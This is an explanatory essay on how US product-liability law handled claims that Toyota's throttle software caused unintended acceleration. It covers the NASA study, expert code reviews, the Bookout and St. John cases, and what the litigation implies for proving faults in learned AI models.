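# What litigation over car software failures teaches about accountability for AI failures

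## What has to be proved when software is blamed for a crash?

Product liability is the law under which makers and sellers pay for harm that defective products cause. It developed around physical goods such as power tools, tyres and cars. As computers took over more of a car's functions, injured people began to bring the same kind of claim over software. Judges, regulators and expert witnesses had to work out whether a program was at fault, often with no broken part to examine. Their answers now matter beyond cars because people also blame injuries on AI systems, whose behaviour nobody wrote line by line.

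Suppose a driver is pulling into a parking space when the car surges forward and hits a wall. She says her foot was on the brake. An engineer takes apart the pedals, the brakes and the throttle (the valve that controls how much air reaches the engine) and finds nothing wrong. In an older car, a cable ran from the accelerator pedal to the throttle, and if it stuck, it might still be stuck when the engineer arrived. This car has electronic throttle control, in which sensors read the pedal and a computer opens the throttle. If the program went wrong for two seconds and then recovered, the engineer would find a working computer. He would also find a working computer if the driver had pressed the accelerator believing it was the brake. People sometimes make this mistake, known as pedal misapplication, and may honestly report afterwards that they were braking.

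### Negligence and product liability

The driver can sue the manufacturer for negligence, product liability, or both. Negligence concerns the manufacturer's conduct. According to *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), the injured person must identify the standard of care the manufacturer owed and prove that the manufacturer fell short of it. For the surging car, that could mean showing that the company skipped tests a careful company would have run.

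Under product liability, the driver must prove that the car was defective when it went on the market and that the defect caused her injury. In principle, she need not prove that anyone was careless. *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Nguyen, 2026), which deals mainly with Australian law, gives the usual reasons for this rule. The maker knows and controls the product, so it is better placed than the buyer to prevent harm, and it can spread the cost of injuries over all buyers through the price.

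The American version took shape in the 1960s. One of its founding cases, listed in a course outline from NYU Law, was *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), in which a new car veered off the road soon after its purchase. The New Jersey court held that a manufacturer who markets and promotes a new car thereby warrants that it is fit for use. Three years later, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, the California Supreme Court held the maker of a defective power tool strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault.

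Even under strict liability of this kind, a product liability claim fails without a defect, however bad the injury. This protection is much narrower than insurance, because people also get hurt by cars that work as they should. The textbook Open Casebook gives the example of Thomas Jenner, who drove into a bicycle shop in a car that nobody had reason to think had malfunctioned.

### What counts as a defect

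Product liability is mostly state law and varies by state. Many courts use terms from the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the field by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The *Restatement* sorts defects into three categories, each with its own legal standard.

- A manufacturing defect is a departure of one unit from the maker's own design. A cracked solder joint in one car's throttle computer would be an example. The maker is liable even if it took every possible care.
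- A design defect is a fault in the design itself, and every unit shares it.
- Failure to warn is liability for not telling users of a danger that the maker knew or should have known about.

Software fits this scheme a little awkwardly. The factory copies the same program into every car of a model, so a programming error, like a design defect, is present in all of them. But nobody intended the error, and a plaintiff can argue that the program departs from the maker's own specification, which is more like a manufacturing defect. Much of the argument over car software has still been about design, for which there are two competing tests.

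Under the consumer-expectations test, the jury decides whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. A car plainly fails this test if it accelerated while the driver was braking. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the danger of a design against its benefits and against feasible safer designs. In the parking-space case, the driver's lawyer might propose a brake override, a few lines of code that cut engine power whenever the driver presses both pedals. It would be cheap, and it would have helped if a fault had left the computer registering a pressed accelerator while she was braking. It would not have helped if she was pressing only the accelerator, so the argument about design also depends on what happened in the car.

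The *Restatement* leans towards the risk-utility test. In most design cases, the plaintiff must show that a safer, reasonable alternative design was available at the time of sale. *Restatement Third, Torts*, a journal commentary on the new rules, calls this by far their most controversial provision, and some states do not follow it. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998) reports that plaintiffs in Minnesota do not have to prove a feasible alternative as part of the basic case. The difference matters for software because someone who cannot identify what went wrong in a program will struggle to describe the design that would have prevented it. The requirement also makes the maker's choices relevant again, so a design claim can look more like negligence than the word "strict" suggests.

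### Could it happen, and did it happen here?

A plaintiff must prove both that the software was defective and that the defect caused the crash. Lawyers divide causation into two parts, general and specific, a division that comes from lawsuits over drugs and chemicals. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the handbook on scientific evidence for US federal judges, explains that general causation means the substance can cause this kind of harm, while specific causation means it caused this plaintiff's harm.

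For the surging car, general causation means that the program can open the throttle without the driver asking, and specific causation means that it did so in that parking space. An engineer can study general causation in a laboratory, using another car of the same model. Proving specific causation depends on evidence that survives from the crash, such as witness accounts, marks on the road, or readings the car happened to record. Software tends to leave little evidence. A computer keeps its working data in memory that needs continuous power, as the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Computer Science* (2025) explains, so a restart can erase the state the program was in when it failed.

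The plaintiff carries the burden of proof, so she loses if she fails to prove a necessary fact. In an American civil case, she must prove it by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not. A jury that finds the two sides' accounts equally probable must therefore find for the manufacturer.

Jurors do not have to put numbers on their beliefs, but numbers help explain how the standard works. Suppose that, after hearing the evidence, a juror gives a 40% chance to a software fault, 35% to the driver pressing the wrong pedal and 25% to a floor mat trapping the accelerator. Software is the most likely explanation, but the plaintiff still loses because 40% is less than half. Now suppose a photograph rules out the floor mat and leaves the other two in the same proportion. The probability of a software fault rises to 40/75, or about 53%, and the plaintiff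 wins on this issue without any new evidence about the software. This is why so much testimony in such cases concerns pedals and mats. Under the malfunction doctrine, courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect in roughly this way, by ruling out other causes.

Many claims end before a jury hears them. A manufacturer can ask the judge for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a claim before trial because no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The judge must read the disputed evidence in favour of the party opposing the motion, and does not decide who is right. The driver's own statement that she was braking counts as evidence at this stage, but it is usually weak evidence about a computer program, so she also needs an expert.

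### Which experts may testify

In federal court, the judge decides under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 whether the jury will hear an expert, and many states have a similar rule. The version in force since December 2023, reproduced in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, requires the side offering the expert to show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony is based on sufficient facts, the methods are reliable, and the opinion reliably applies those methods to the case.

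The judge's role as gatekeeper goes back to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects. Until then most courts had admitted scientific testimony if the relevant scientists generally accepted the method. The Supreme Court made that one consideration among several and told judges to assess reliability themselves. Lawyers usually count four *Daubert* factors:

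1. whether anyone has tested the theory or technique, or could test it;
2. whether it has been through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential rate of error, together with the standards that control its use;
4. whether the relevant experts generally accept it.

The National Academies count five factors because they list the controlling standards separately. The factors are a guide, and a judge may give them different weight in different fields. The side offering the testimony must show that the expert's method is probably sound, but it need not convince the judge that the conclusion is probably true. Two experts who contradict each other may therefore both testify.

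In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court later extended judges' gatekeeping duty beyond scientists to engineers and other specialists. The facts resemble those of the surging car. A tyre had failed, and an expert proposed to testify that it was defective because he had ruled out other causes, such as driving on too little air. He looked for four signs of misuse that he had chosen himself, and discounted those he found. The trial judge excluded his testimony, and the Supreme Court held that this was within the judge's discretion. Experts may still reason by elimination under the ruling. But an expert who blames the software because he has excluded everything else should expect questions about how he ruled out the driver's foot on the pedal, and whether anyone else in his field would have done it that way.

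Excluding a plaintiff's experts often ends the case. The 2011 edition of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for judges, says that plaintiffs who lose their expert proof on a crucial issue "cannot win" and usually never reach a jury. In *Daubert* itself, the appeals court found the plaintiffs' expert testimony inadmissible when the case returned to it, and upheld summary judgment for the drug company.

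### Code and weights

What an expert can say about a program depends on the kind of program. The one that opens the throttle is embedded software, which is built into a device to control it. Programmers write it as source code, a series of steps in a language people can read, and often a program called a compiler translates those steps into a form the chip can run. An expert who has the source code can follow it from the pedal sensor to the throttle, point to a particular line or a missing check, and explain what the computer will do there.

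Examining software for defects takes a lot of work. The Linux operating system has about 28 million lines of source code, by the National Academies' count, and most companies keep their code secret. When the software is central to a case, a court can order the company to show the code to the other side's experts, who often have to read it on a secure machine with no network connection. Plaintiffs suing Toyota relied on such a review to argue that its throttle software was defective. Even a review that finds a flaw mostly helps show general causation, meaning that the flaw can cause crashes, and does not prove that it caused a particular one.

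A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights, which training on data has set. To build one that recognises pedestrians, engineers collect a great many images with labels, feed them through a network of simple calculating units, and let a training procedure adjust the weights, over and over, until the outputs mostly match the labels. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. In the simplest kind, it passes a signal on if

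w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > threshold,

where the x's are the inputs and the w's are the weights.

Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, use the example of a man called Sam who is deciding whether to go surfing. His formula weighs the water temperature, wave height, weather and number of recent shark sightings, with a negative weight on shark sightings. Anyone can read the formula because Sam chose the inputs and knows what each weight stands for. In a large trained network, most units take their inputs from other units, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. An expert can print out every weight and still not know which of them, if any, relate to pedestrians. Reading the weights does not show what the model will do, so someone has to run it to find out.

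Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that a look inside such systems reveals "vast matrices of billions of numbers", and repeated a colleague's remark that they are "grown more than they are built". In a 2026 essay that Lockwood excerpts, Amodei reported that Anthropic could now identify tens of millions of "features" inside its model Claude that correspond to ideas a person would recognise. These features do not amount to a readable program, and in September Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) still described the research as an effort to see inside the machines.

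A learned model can also fail without containing anything a programmer would call a mistake. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that image-recognition systems can miss objects in unfamiliar lighting, from a new angle or against a new background. If a car's model misses a pedestrian at dusk, the ordinary code around it may have no bugs, and the training may have run as its designers intended.

Product liability law developed around faults that someone could in principle identify, such as a cracked joint or a bad line of code. A temporary software failure may leave no trace after a crash, and a learned model may never have had a faulty line of code. What should an injured person have to prove, and what should count as proof, when no one can identify the fault?

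## What did the experts find in Toyota's throttle software?

Toyota introduced electronic throttle control on the Camry in the 2002 model year. Over the following decade, thousands of American drivers complained to the government about unintended acceleration, saying their Toyotas had sped up when they had not meant them to. Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in 2009 and 2010 for two mechanical faults, accelerator pedals that stuck and floor mats that could trap the pedals. Its 2014 criminal settlement concerned the same faults. Many complaints seemed to fit neither fault, and early in 2010 members of Congress asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, to find out whether the electronics were to blame. NHTSA called in engineers from NASA.

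### The NASA study

NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011) investigated whether the throttle system had weaknesses that could make a car accelerate by itself, and whether those weaknesses could realistically show up in ordinary driving. It concentrated on the 2005 Camry with a four-cylinder engine. It did not examine the standards and procedures Toyota had used to keep its design safe, which later became a large part of the case against the company.

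The experts began with the 426,911 complaints that NHTSA had received from owners of all makes between 2000 and 2010. Reviewers classed 9,698 of them as unintended acceleration. Of these, 3,054 involved Toyotas, including 831 Camrys. Such reports are rare, at about one a year for every 100,000 vehicles. In more than half of the events the team reviewed, the throttle seemed to have opened wide for no known reason, and many drivers also said the brakes had not controlled the car. Later inspections usually found no fault in the throttle or the brakes.

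From April to August 2010, NASA's software team studied more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's source code at two sites in California. The team ran programs that scan code for common mistakes, built mathematical models of the throttle functions, and checked the models against real cars. Other engineers tested six cars that NHTSA had obtained from owners who had complained. They exposed the cars to radio fields of up to 250 volts per metre, compared with the 30 or so typically used in certification tests, and no throttle opened.

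NASA could think of two ways for the electronics to open the throttle wide without leaving a trouble code, the record a car stores when it detects a fault. One required two electrical faults in the pedal sensors, with just the right resistances to imitate a driver pressing the pedal. One pedal from a complainant's car had half of this combination. A tin whisker, a hair of metal that can grow out of tin plating, had partly shorted the two sensor signals together. But NASA found no sign in the warranty records or the six cars that the full combination was occurring.

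The other possibility was a software malfunction in the main processor. To escape detection, the malfunction would have to open the throttle while the same processor kept timing the fuel and spark correctly, resetting its own safety timer, and exchanging normal messages with a second processor that monitored it. The engineers searched the code for a path that would do all this and found none.

They wrote that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur", although their tests had not shown the electronics to be a likely cause of wide throttle openings. They also noted that no tool existed for capturing the state of the software before an incident. The U.S. Department of Transportation was much less careful when it announced the results. On 8 February, Automotive Fleet (2011) quoted Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood as saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed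 acceleration in Toyotas."

NASA's conclusions also depended on what Toyota had told it about the computer's memory. An electrical disturbance or a stray particle can flip a stored bit, a single 0 or 1. NASA believed that both processors had error detection and correction, circuitry that repairs a single flipped bit before the software uses it. The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, later concluded that the main processor's working memory in the 2005 Camry had no such circuitry. He testified that Toyota had told NASA in an email that it did, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of Toyota. If Barr was right, NASA's search for coding errors is unaffected, but its reassurance about random memory faults is much weaker.

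### Barr's review of the source code

Lawyers for people suing Toyota hired Barr, an embedded software consultant, in 2011. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) wrote that he had led a team of seven engineers from January 2012 and had produced an expert report of more than 800 pages by April 2013.

The team could read the code only in a secure room in Maryland. Safety Research & Strategies described it as the size of a hotel room, with five cubicles and guards who kept anyone from carrying paper in or out or wearing a belt or watch. The federal judge overseeing the combined Toyota lawsuits had limited access to twelve plaintiffs' experts. Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also testified against Toyota, asked to see the code, but Toyota objected and the judge did not let him see it. He based his opinions about the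 code on summaries by NASA and Barr. Outsiders are in an even worse position, since they can read Barr's slides and the testimony but cannot check either against the code.

Barr's team had more time than NASA and looked at parts that NASA had not reviewed, including the internals of the operating system, which schedules the processor's jobs. The team also examined the code in the monitor chip, a second processor that checks the main one. A supplier, Denso, had written that code, and Toyota had never reviewed it and did not have a copy.

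One finding concerned the stack, the memory where a program keeps temporary working values. If the stack outgrows its space, it overwrites whatever is stored next to it. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides Barr showed the jury, states that Toyota told NASA the software used at most 41% of its 4,096-byte stack, but Barr calculated 94%. He said Toyota's analysis had left out about 350 functions and the memory the operating system needs whenever it switches between jobs. Even the 94% left out recursion, which Toyota's code used. A recursive function calls itself and takes more of the stack each time, so the maximum stack use is hard to determine.

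### How a dead task could hold the throttle open

The Camry's main processor ran 24 tasks, jobs that take turns on the processor so quickly that they seem to run at once. One task might time the spark in a cylinder, and another might read the wheel speed. The operating system kept a record in memory of which tasks to run. Barr theorized that a change to that record could cause task death, in which one task silently stops while the others keep running.

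The most important software task used the position of the accelerator pedal to calculate how far to open the throttle. It also handled cruise control. The lawyers called it Task X because its real name was confidential.

1. A bit flips in the operating system's record of tasks. The cause could be a hardware disturbance or a software error such as a stack overflow.
2. The operating system stops running Task X. Nothing now recalculates the throttle command, which Task X normally updated every 8 milliseconds.
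3. A separate task, which drives the throttle motor, is still alive. It goes on holding the throttle at the last command it received, and pressing or releasing the accelerator has no effect.
4. The fail-safes do not act. NASA had counted five fail-safe modes, such as cutting the fuel when the driver releases the accelerator, and all five were inside Task X. So was the code behind most of the trouble codes.
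5. The watchdog does not restart the computer. A watchdog is a timer that resets the processor unless the software keeps restarting the countdown. In a good design, the software does so only after checking that every task is alive. Barr found that a routine tied to the processor's clock restarted the countdown in the Camry, and it could go on doing so after most tasks had died.

The throttle could also open further than the driver had ever commanded. Toyota protected many important values by mirroring, which means storing a second copy and comparing the two. Barr found no mirror for the throttle command or for the operating system's record of tasks. The rest of the software would treat a corrupted throttle command as a press on the accelerator.

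The plaintiffs' experts tested this by killing tasks in real Camrys. In one run on Barr's slides, the set speed was 68 mph when Task X died. The throttle stuck open and the car went past 90 mph. The unintended acceleration lasted 30 seconds, and no fail-safe acted. In another run, at about 45 mph, the driver's foot was resting on the brake when the task died. The accelerator pedal stopped having any effect, and nothing intervened for more than 30 seconds. That run ended only after the driver lifted the foot completely off the brake.

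This requirement came from the monitor chip. One of its checks compared its own reading of the brake pedal with the main processor's, and it could detect that Task X had died only when the driver pressed or released the brake. If the driver was off the brake when the task died and then pressed it, the chip cut the power. If the driver was already braking, even lightly, the check could not detect the failure until the driver let go of the brake, which a frightened driver in a runaway car is unlikely to do.

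The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) shows Koopman agreeing, under cross-examination by Toyota's lawyer, that in one expert's tests the throttle had closed almost instantly every time someone applied the brake. Koopman answered that the car had been accelerating by itself until then, and that there was an exception when the driver's foot was already on the brake. He also conceded that Barr had been wrong, in earlier work, to conclude that the monitor chip could not independently cut power to the throttle motor. Koopman had relied on that conclusion in a report for another case, but he said that none of his opinions in the Oklahoma trial depended on it.

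In the previous section's terms, the vehicle tests are evidence of general causation. They show what happens once Task X is dead, but not how often it dies outside a test, or whether it ever has. Barr's slides also list what happened when testers killed each of the 24 tasks separately. For 15 of the tasks, the car failed to detect the death in at least one test, and the watchdog reset the computer for only one task. Since any combination of tasks could die, there were more than 16 million possible combinations (2²⁴), each of which could occur at any speed and pedal position.

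Toyota had argued that it could not reproduce the failure, but Koopman explained that this proved little. He estimated that Toyota's test vehicles had driven for about a million hours. If Toyota sold 400,000 Camrys in a year and each was driven for an hour a day, they would total about 145 million hours over the next year. A fault that appears once in ten million hours would probably never have come up in the tests, yet it would occur in those cars about 14 times a year.

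Koopman's main criticism was that the throttle system's architecture had a single point of failure, one component whose failure can make the whole system dangerous. For example, both processors depended on the same converter to turn the pedal signals into numbers, and many fail-safes ran on the processor they were supposed to check. He thought NASA's description of the system supported his view, but NASA never used the term "single point of failure" and had found that the safety features guarded against single failures and some double ones. Toyota's lawyer read that finding to the jury and got Koopman to admit that he had left it out of his slides.

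Barr proposed having the monitor chip restart the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He put the added cost per car at $0.00, because the chip already had the necessary inputs and spare capacity. His proposal gave the jury a safer alternative design to consider.

### Coding rules and complexity scores

The jury also heard a good deal about the general quality of the code. Much of this testimony concerned MISRA C, a coding standard named after the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association. A coding standard is a set of rules for writing programs, usually stricter than the rules of the language itself. In C, "a == b" tests whether two values are equal, while "a = b" replaces the first value with the second. A programmer who leaves out one equals sign in a test may get a program that runs but overwrites a value without warning. MISRA C forbids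 using "a = b" in a test, although the language allows it. Koopman chose this rule as an example only because it is easy to explain, and Toyota did not break it, but Toyota did break the rule against recursion.

The 1998 edition of the MISRA C coding standard had 127 rules. NASA checked Toyota's code against 35 of them and found 7,134 violations. Barr checked the code against the 2004 edition and found 81,514. Koopman said that accepted practice was to have no violations, because a programmer with a good reason to break a rule should write the reason down, and the violation then no longer counts.

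Koopman used a paper by a Toyota employee named Kawana to estimate the number of bugs from the number of violations. By his reading, every 30 violations went with an average of three minor bugs and one major one. At that rate, 81,514 violations would mean about 2,717 major bugs. He did not claim that this count was exact, but said "it is not ten".

The figure is uncertain because it assumes that Kawana counted violations the same way Barr did, and the same ratio applied to NASA's smaller count would give only about 240. Still, there would be some serious bugs even if Kawana's ratio were a hundred times too high, because 81,514 violations would then predict 27 major bugs. But even if the ratio is exactly right, 29 of every 30 violations don't correspond to a major bug. Koopman's examples of sloppy code included variables that the program declares but never uses, which may be harmless. A major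 bug may also have nothing to do with the throttle. The count is therefore a good reason to distrust the program as a whole, but it hardly helps in deciding what happened in a particular car.

The Camry's software had more than 10,000 global variables, which are stored values that any part of the program can read or change. When one holds a wrong value, any of hundreds of functions may have put it there. Koopman said that the ideal number of global variables was zero and that five or ten might be acceptable in practice.

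Cyclomatic complexity measures how many ways there are through a function, a named block of code that does one job. For simple yes-or-no decisions,

complexity = number of decisions + 1.

A function with no decisions has a complexity score of 1, and each "if" adds another. The number of possible routes can grow much faster than the score. For example, ten independent decisions in a row allow 1,024 combinations. Koopman cited a common rule of thumb that a function scoring above 50 is untestable in practice, and that any change to one scoring above about 75 will probably introduce a new bug. Barr counted 67 functions above 50. The one that calculated the throttle angle scored 146 and was 20 pages long.

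Toyota had answers to some of these criticisms. A Toyota witness named Ishii testified that only five carmakers complied with MISRA C at the time. Toyota had its own coding rules, and no law required it to use MISRA's. Barr replied that the code broke at least 32% of Toyota's own rules. Ishii also said in his deposition that all software has bugs and that what matters is whether a bug is important. That is fair, but it is a weak defense if, as Barr told the jury, Toyota had no system for tracking bugs.

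### The Bookout and Uno trials

On the evening of 20 September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving Highway 69 near Eufaula, Oklahoma, in her 2005 Camry with her friend Barbara Schwarz. By her account the car would not slow down. She pulled the parking brake, and the rear tyres left skid marks on the ramp, 150 feet long on the right and 25 feet on the left. The Camry crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Schwarz died of her injuries, and Bookout spent five months recovering.

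Bookout had driven the car 9,600 miles over two years without trouble from the engine or brakes. Toyota's lawyer listed about ten engineers and scientists who had inspected the car after the crash. He said they had found nothing in the engine or brakes that could explain what happened. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake.

Koopman testified at the trial that the throttle system was defective and could cause unintended acceleration, but he gave no opinion on whether it had caused this crash. Barr told the jury that an undetected death of Task X was more likely than not the cause of the crash.

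In late October 2013, the jury found for Bookout and Schwarz's family and awarded $1.5 million for each victim. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which allowed it to consider punitive damages, meant to punish conduct, in addition to compensation. Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum within hours, before the jury could set the punitive damages.

Barr described the verdict as a decision that defects in Toyota's software had directly caused the crash. Graham Esdale, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, attributed it in good part to the skid marks, which he thought showed that Bookout was braking. "Toyota just couldn't explain those away," he said. Both explanations can be true, but if Esdale was right, the many hours of testimony about tasks and watchdogs may have mattered mainly because they made the driver's story believable.

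Two weeks earlier, a Los Angeles jury had cleared Toyota in another fatal crash. The Superior Court of California's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2013) dates the opening statements in that trial to 8 August. Noriko Uno had died in 2009 when her 2006 Camry sped out of control after another car struck it. Her family mainly argued that Toyota should have fitted a brake override. The jury blamed the other driver and did not find the Camry defective.

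The Uno jury did not hear the case against the software, so its verdict does not contradict the Oklahoma jury's. Barr wrote that the Oklahoma jury was the first to hear any expert opinion on defects in Toyota's code, because earlier cases had come before his team had access to the code, relied on other theories, or settled. About 500 personal-injury cases were still pending, including *St. John*, in which a federal judge had ruled on what the same experts could say.

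### Wrong pedal or dead task?

The case for pedal misapplication is strong. Drivers reported unintended acceleration long before cars had electronic throttles, and Koopman accepted that a study of those older cars had found pedal misapplication to be a common cause. NASA found no consistent rise in complaints when Toyota moved to electronic throttles. They went up a little for some models and down for others. A steady rate of software failures should not depend on the news, but complaints jumped after news coverage. At the Oklahoma trial, Toyota's lawyer presented an analysis by Paul Fischbeck, also of Carnegie Mellon, in which complaints fell back once the publicity had died down in 2010.

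The brake complaints strengthen the case that drivers pressed the wrong pedal. In a typical complaint, the engine races and the brakes seem not to work, but afterwards both are fine. If the electronics were responsible, it seems that two separate systems would have to fail at the same moment and then recover, whereas pressing the accelerator instead of the brake would explain both problems. NASA found no electrical path by which the throttle system could disable the brakes. NHTSA also showed that a six-cylinder 2005 Camry at up to 30 mph could still decelerate at 0.25 g with its throttle 35 degrees open, even after the brakes had lost their power assistance.

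The plaintiffs had a good reply on the brakes. The power brakes in these cars relied on vacuum from the engine, and a wide-open throttle largely removes that vacuum. If the driver then pumps the pedal, the reserve runs out. One failure could therefore cause both a racing engine and weak brakes. NHTSA's driver had to press the pedal with 112 pounds of force, which would be hard for some drivers, and the demonstration did not cover highway speeds.

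The complaint figures are also less decisive than they look. Koopman pointed out that Fischbeck had counted reports, and people may stop reporting a problem once it leaves the news. The plaintiffs' lawyer said that Jim Lentz, the head of Toyota's US sales company, had testified to a 400% increase in unintended acceleration in Camrys when electronic throttles arrived. That increase is hard to reconcile with NASA's reading. NASA itself warned that voluntary complaints may not give reliable rates or trends.

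Recorded data could have settled some individual cases. Event data recorders save a few seconds of information around a crash, and the U.S. Department of Transportation cited their readings when it called for research on drivers pressing the wrong pedal. But the 2005 Camry's recorder saved nothing from before the crash, so it could not show which pedal Bookout had pressed.

The physical evidence from the ramp does not settle it either. The skid marks show that Bookout pulled the parking brake and was trying hard to stop, but a driver pressing the accelerator by mistake might do the same. A crash reconstructionist for the plaintiffs calculated that the Camry should have stopped in a shorter distance if the throttle had been closed, but a foot on the accelerator also opens the throttle. Barr thought task death would explain a report that the car had sped up when the driver pumped the brakes,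 because many people who pump a brake never fully release it. Someone pumping the accelerator by mistake would also feel the car speed up.

The best evidence against a pedal error came from the two women in the car. Bookout said that she had been braking, and Barr's slides cite Schwarz as a witness that the driver was alert and using the brakes. Barr added that photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal and that inspectors had found no mechanical fault. He was reasoning by elimination, and he ruled out driver error largely on the women's word. Jurors can reasonably believe such witnesses, but a sincere witness can still be wrong about which pedal was pressed.

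Nobody knew how common each kind of failure was. NASA said that the available data could not show how often pedal misapplication was the underlying cause. One of Koopman's slides implied a dangerous fault every 11.6 days, presumably somewhere among all the cars on the road. He agreed that he had used general industry failure rates, not measurements from Toyota's system, and had made no allowance for the fail-safes.

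No reviewer showed that a particular bug caused a particular crash. Barr told the jury that he could not identify "with 100% certainty the specific software defects" at work in Bookout's car. He blamed this partly on Toyota, because restarting the car erased any sign of a dead task. The operating system produced error codes when something went wrong with a task, but Toyota's software discarded most of them. If Toyota had stored them, the experts might have found a record of a dead Task X.

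## Can an injured person win without naming the bug?

In many states, a claim can proceed even if the plaintiff cannot identify the specific defect, because courts have long let juries infer a fault from the circumstances of an accident. Manufacturers still often argue that such a plaintiff has no case. In a suit before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, the plaintiffs blamed a stray cruise-control signal for a Kia's acceleration to more than 90 mph. Kia replied that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal, and that in any event the plaintiffs had not identified a specific defect.

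### Inferring a fault from the accident

The older form of this inference belongs to the law of negligence and goes by the Latin name *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's upper window and injured a man in the street. He could not say who had let it fall, or how. The court let him rely on the accident itself, because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. In its traditional form the rule has three conditions:

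1. the accident is of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence;
2. the thing that caused it was under the defendant's control;
3. the injured person did not help to cause it.

The second condition is hard to meet in car cases. The manufacturer gave up control when it sold the car, perhaps years before the crash, and since then the owner has driven it and mechanics have worked on it. The third is also hard to meet, because the main dispute is usually whether the driver caused the acceleration herself.

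The malfunction doctrine adapts the same reasoning to product liability. The plaintiff asks the jury to infer a defect instead of carelessness, and she need not show that the maker was in control at the time. The usual statement of the rule is section 3 of the *Restatement* on product liability. The federal judge overseeing the combined Toyota lawsuits applied it to the Camry's software in October 2013. As Selna (2013), in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, set out, the plaintiff does not have to prove a specific defect if the incident meets two conditions:

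- it was of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect;
- in this particular case, it was not solely the result of causes other than a defect that existed when the product was sold.

The burden of proof does not move. A jury may draw the inference, but it does not have to.

One of the *Restatement*'s illustrations particularly impressed Selna. The driver of a car with 300 miles on the odometer feels something crack below the steering column. The wheel spins to the right and the car hits a wall. Her expert believes that a steering defect caused the crash and can name four that might have done it, but cannot say that any one of them is more likely than not. She can still win, because she only has to prove that there was a defect. If a juror gives each of the four defects a 20% chance and leaves 20% for something other than a defect, the chance of a defect is 80%, even though no single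 one comes close to 50%.

This greatly helps someone suing over software, since a reviewer may find a dozen ways for a program to fail and never learn which of them happened. But the driver in the illustration had evidence that a Camry owner usually lacks. She felt something break, and her car was almost new, so wear and bad repairs were unlikely causes. When a car surges and the driver says she was braking, a well-known explanation is that she pressed the accelerator by mistake. So it is not obvious that unintended acceleration "ordinarily" results from a defect, as the first condition requires.

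### A Camry at a stop sign

On 15 April 2009, Ida Starr St. John stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign in front of a school. She later testified that when she took her foot off the brake, the car "just went wild". It crossed the school grounds, struck a sign and a pine tree, and hit a brick column at the entrance to the gymnasium. She said it kept speeding up while she was braking, and people at the scene heard her say repeatedly that the car would not stop. She testified twice under oath before she died in 2012, and her estate pursued the claim.

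There was little physical evidence for her account. One witness had seen fresh tyre marks on the road, and another had seen her steer around a parked car. A reconstructionist working for the estate calculated that the Camry could have reached 51 mph by impact. The car's recorder showed 44 to 48 mph. He thought the difference might be due to braking, or to the throttle being less than fully open.

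Unlike Jean Bookout's experts, the experts for St. John's estate also needed something that could open the throttle. Task death can leave the throttle stuck at the last position the computer commanded. St. John's car was waiting at a stop sign, where that position is idle, and a throttle stuck at idle would not send the car across a schoolyard.

One of its experts, Carl Muckenhirn, read the source code and believed he had found the bug. In a particular set of circumstances, it would change the target throttle angle from about 6.5 degrees (idle) to 84 degrees (wide open). Barr called it the full-throttle bug.

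*Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug* (Bronstad, 2013) reported that Toyota's lawyers questioned Barr under oath on 3 July 2013 and moved on 9 August to strike his report on the bug, arguing that it was a new theory of defect. Plaintiffs' lawyer Todd Walburg answered that Barr was only supplementing earlier testimony. Judge Selna struck the report. In October he also barred every expert from testifying about the bug, because Muckenhirn had said that it could be tested and nobody had tested it. An engineer could have triggered the bug and checked whether Toyota's fail-safe limited the effect. The estate's lawyer objected that Muckenhirn had meant only that the fail-safe could be tested. Selna reread the testimony and decided that the lawyer was partly right, but he did not change his ruling. He thought the experts had probably found the bug too late to test it.

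The judge was much more lenient about theories that he thought nobody could test, writing that experts "cannot be faulted for failing to test the untestable". Muckenhirn also believed that memory corruption, in which stored values are overwritten, could have opened the throttle from idle. He compared it to "a shotgun blast" that damages many locations at once. Neither he nor any other expert could point to a specific instance of corruption that had made a Camry accelerate. The judge still admitted this opinion, along with Koopman's testimony that the converter for the pedal signals was a single point of failure.

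The combined effect is a little strange, because the estate lost its most specific theory but kept its vaguest one. This can reasonably be defended on the grounds that an expert who makes a checkable claim without checking it has used a poor method, and that jurors might give a named bug a great deal of weight. As a general policy, though, it rewards experts for stopping before they find a specific bug.

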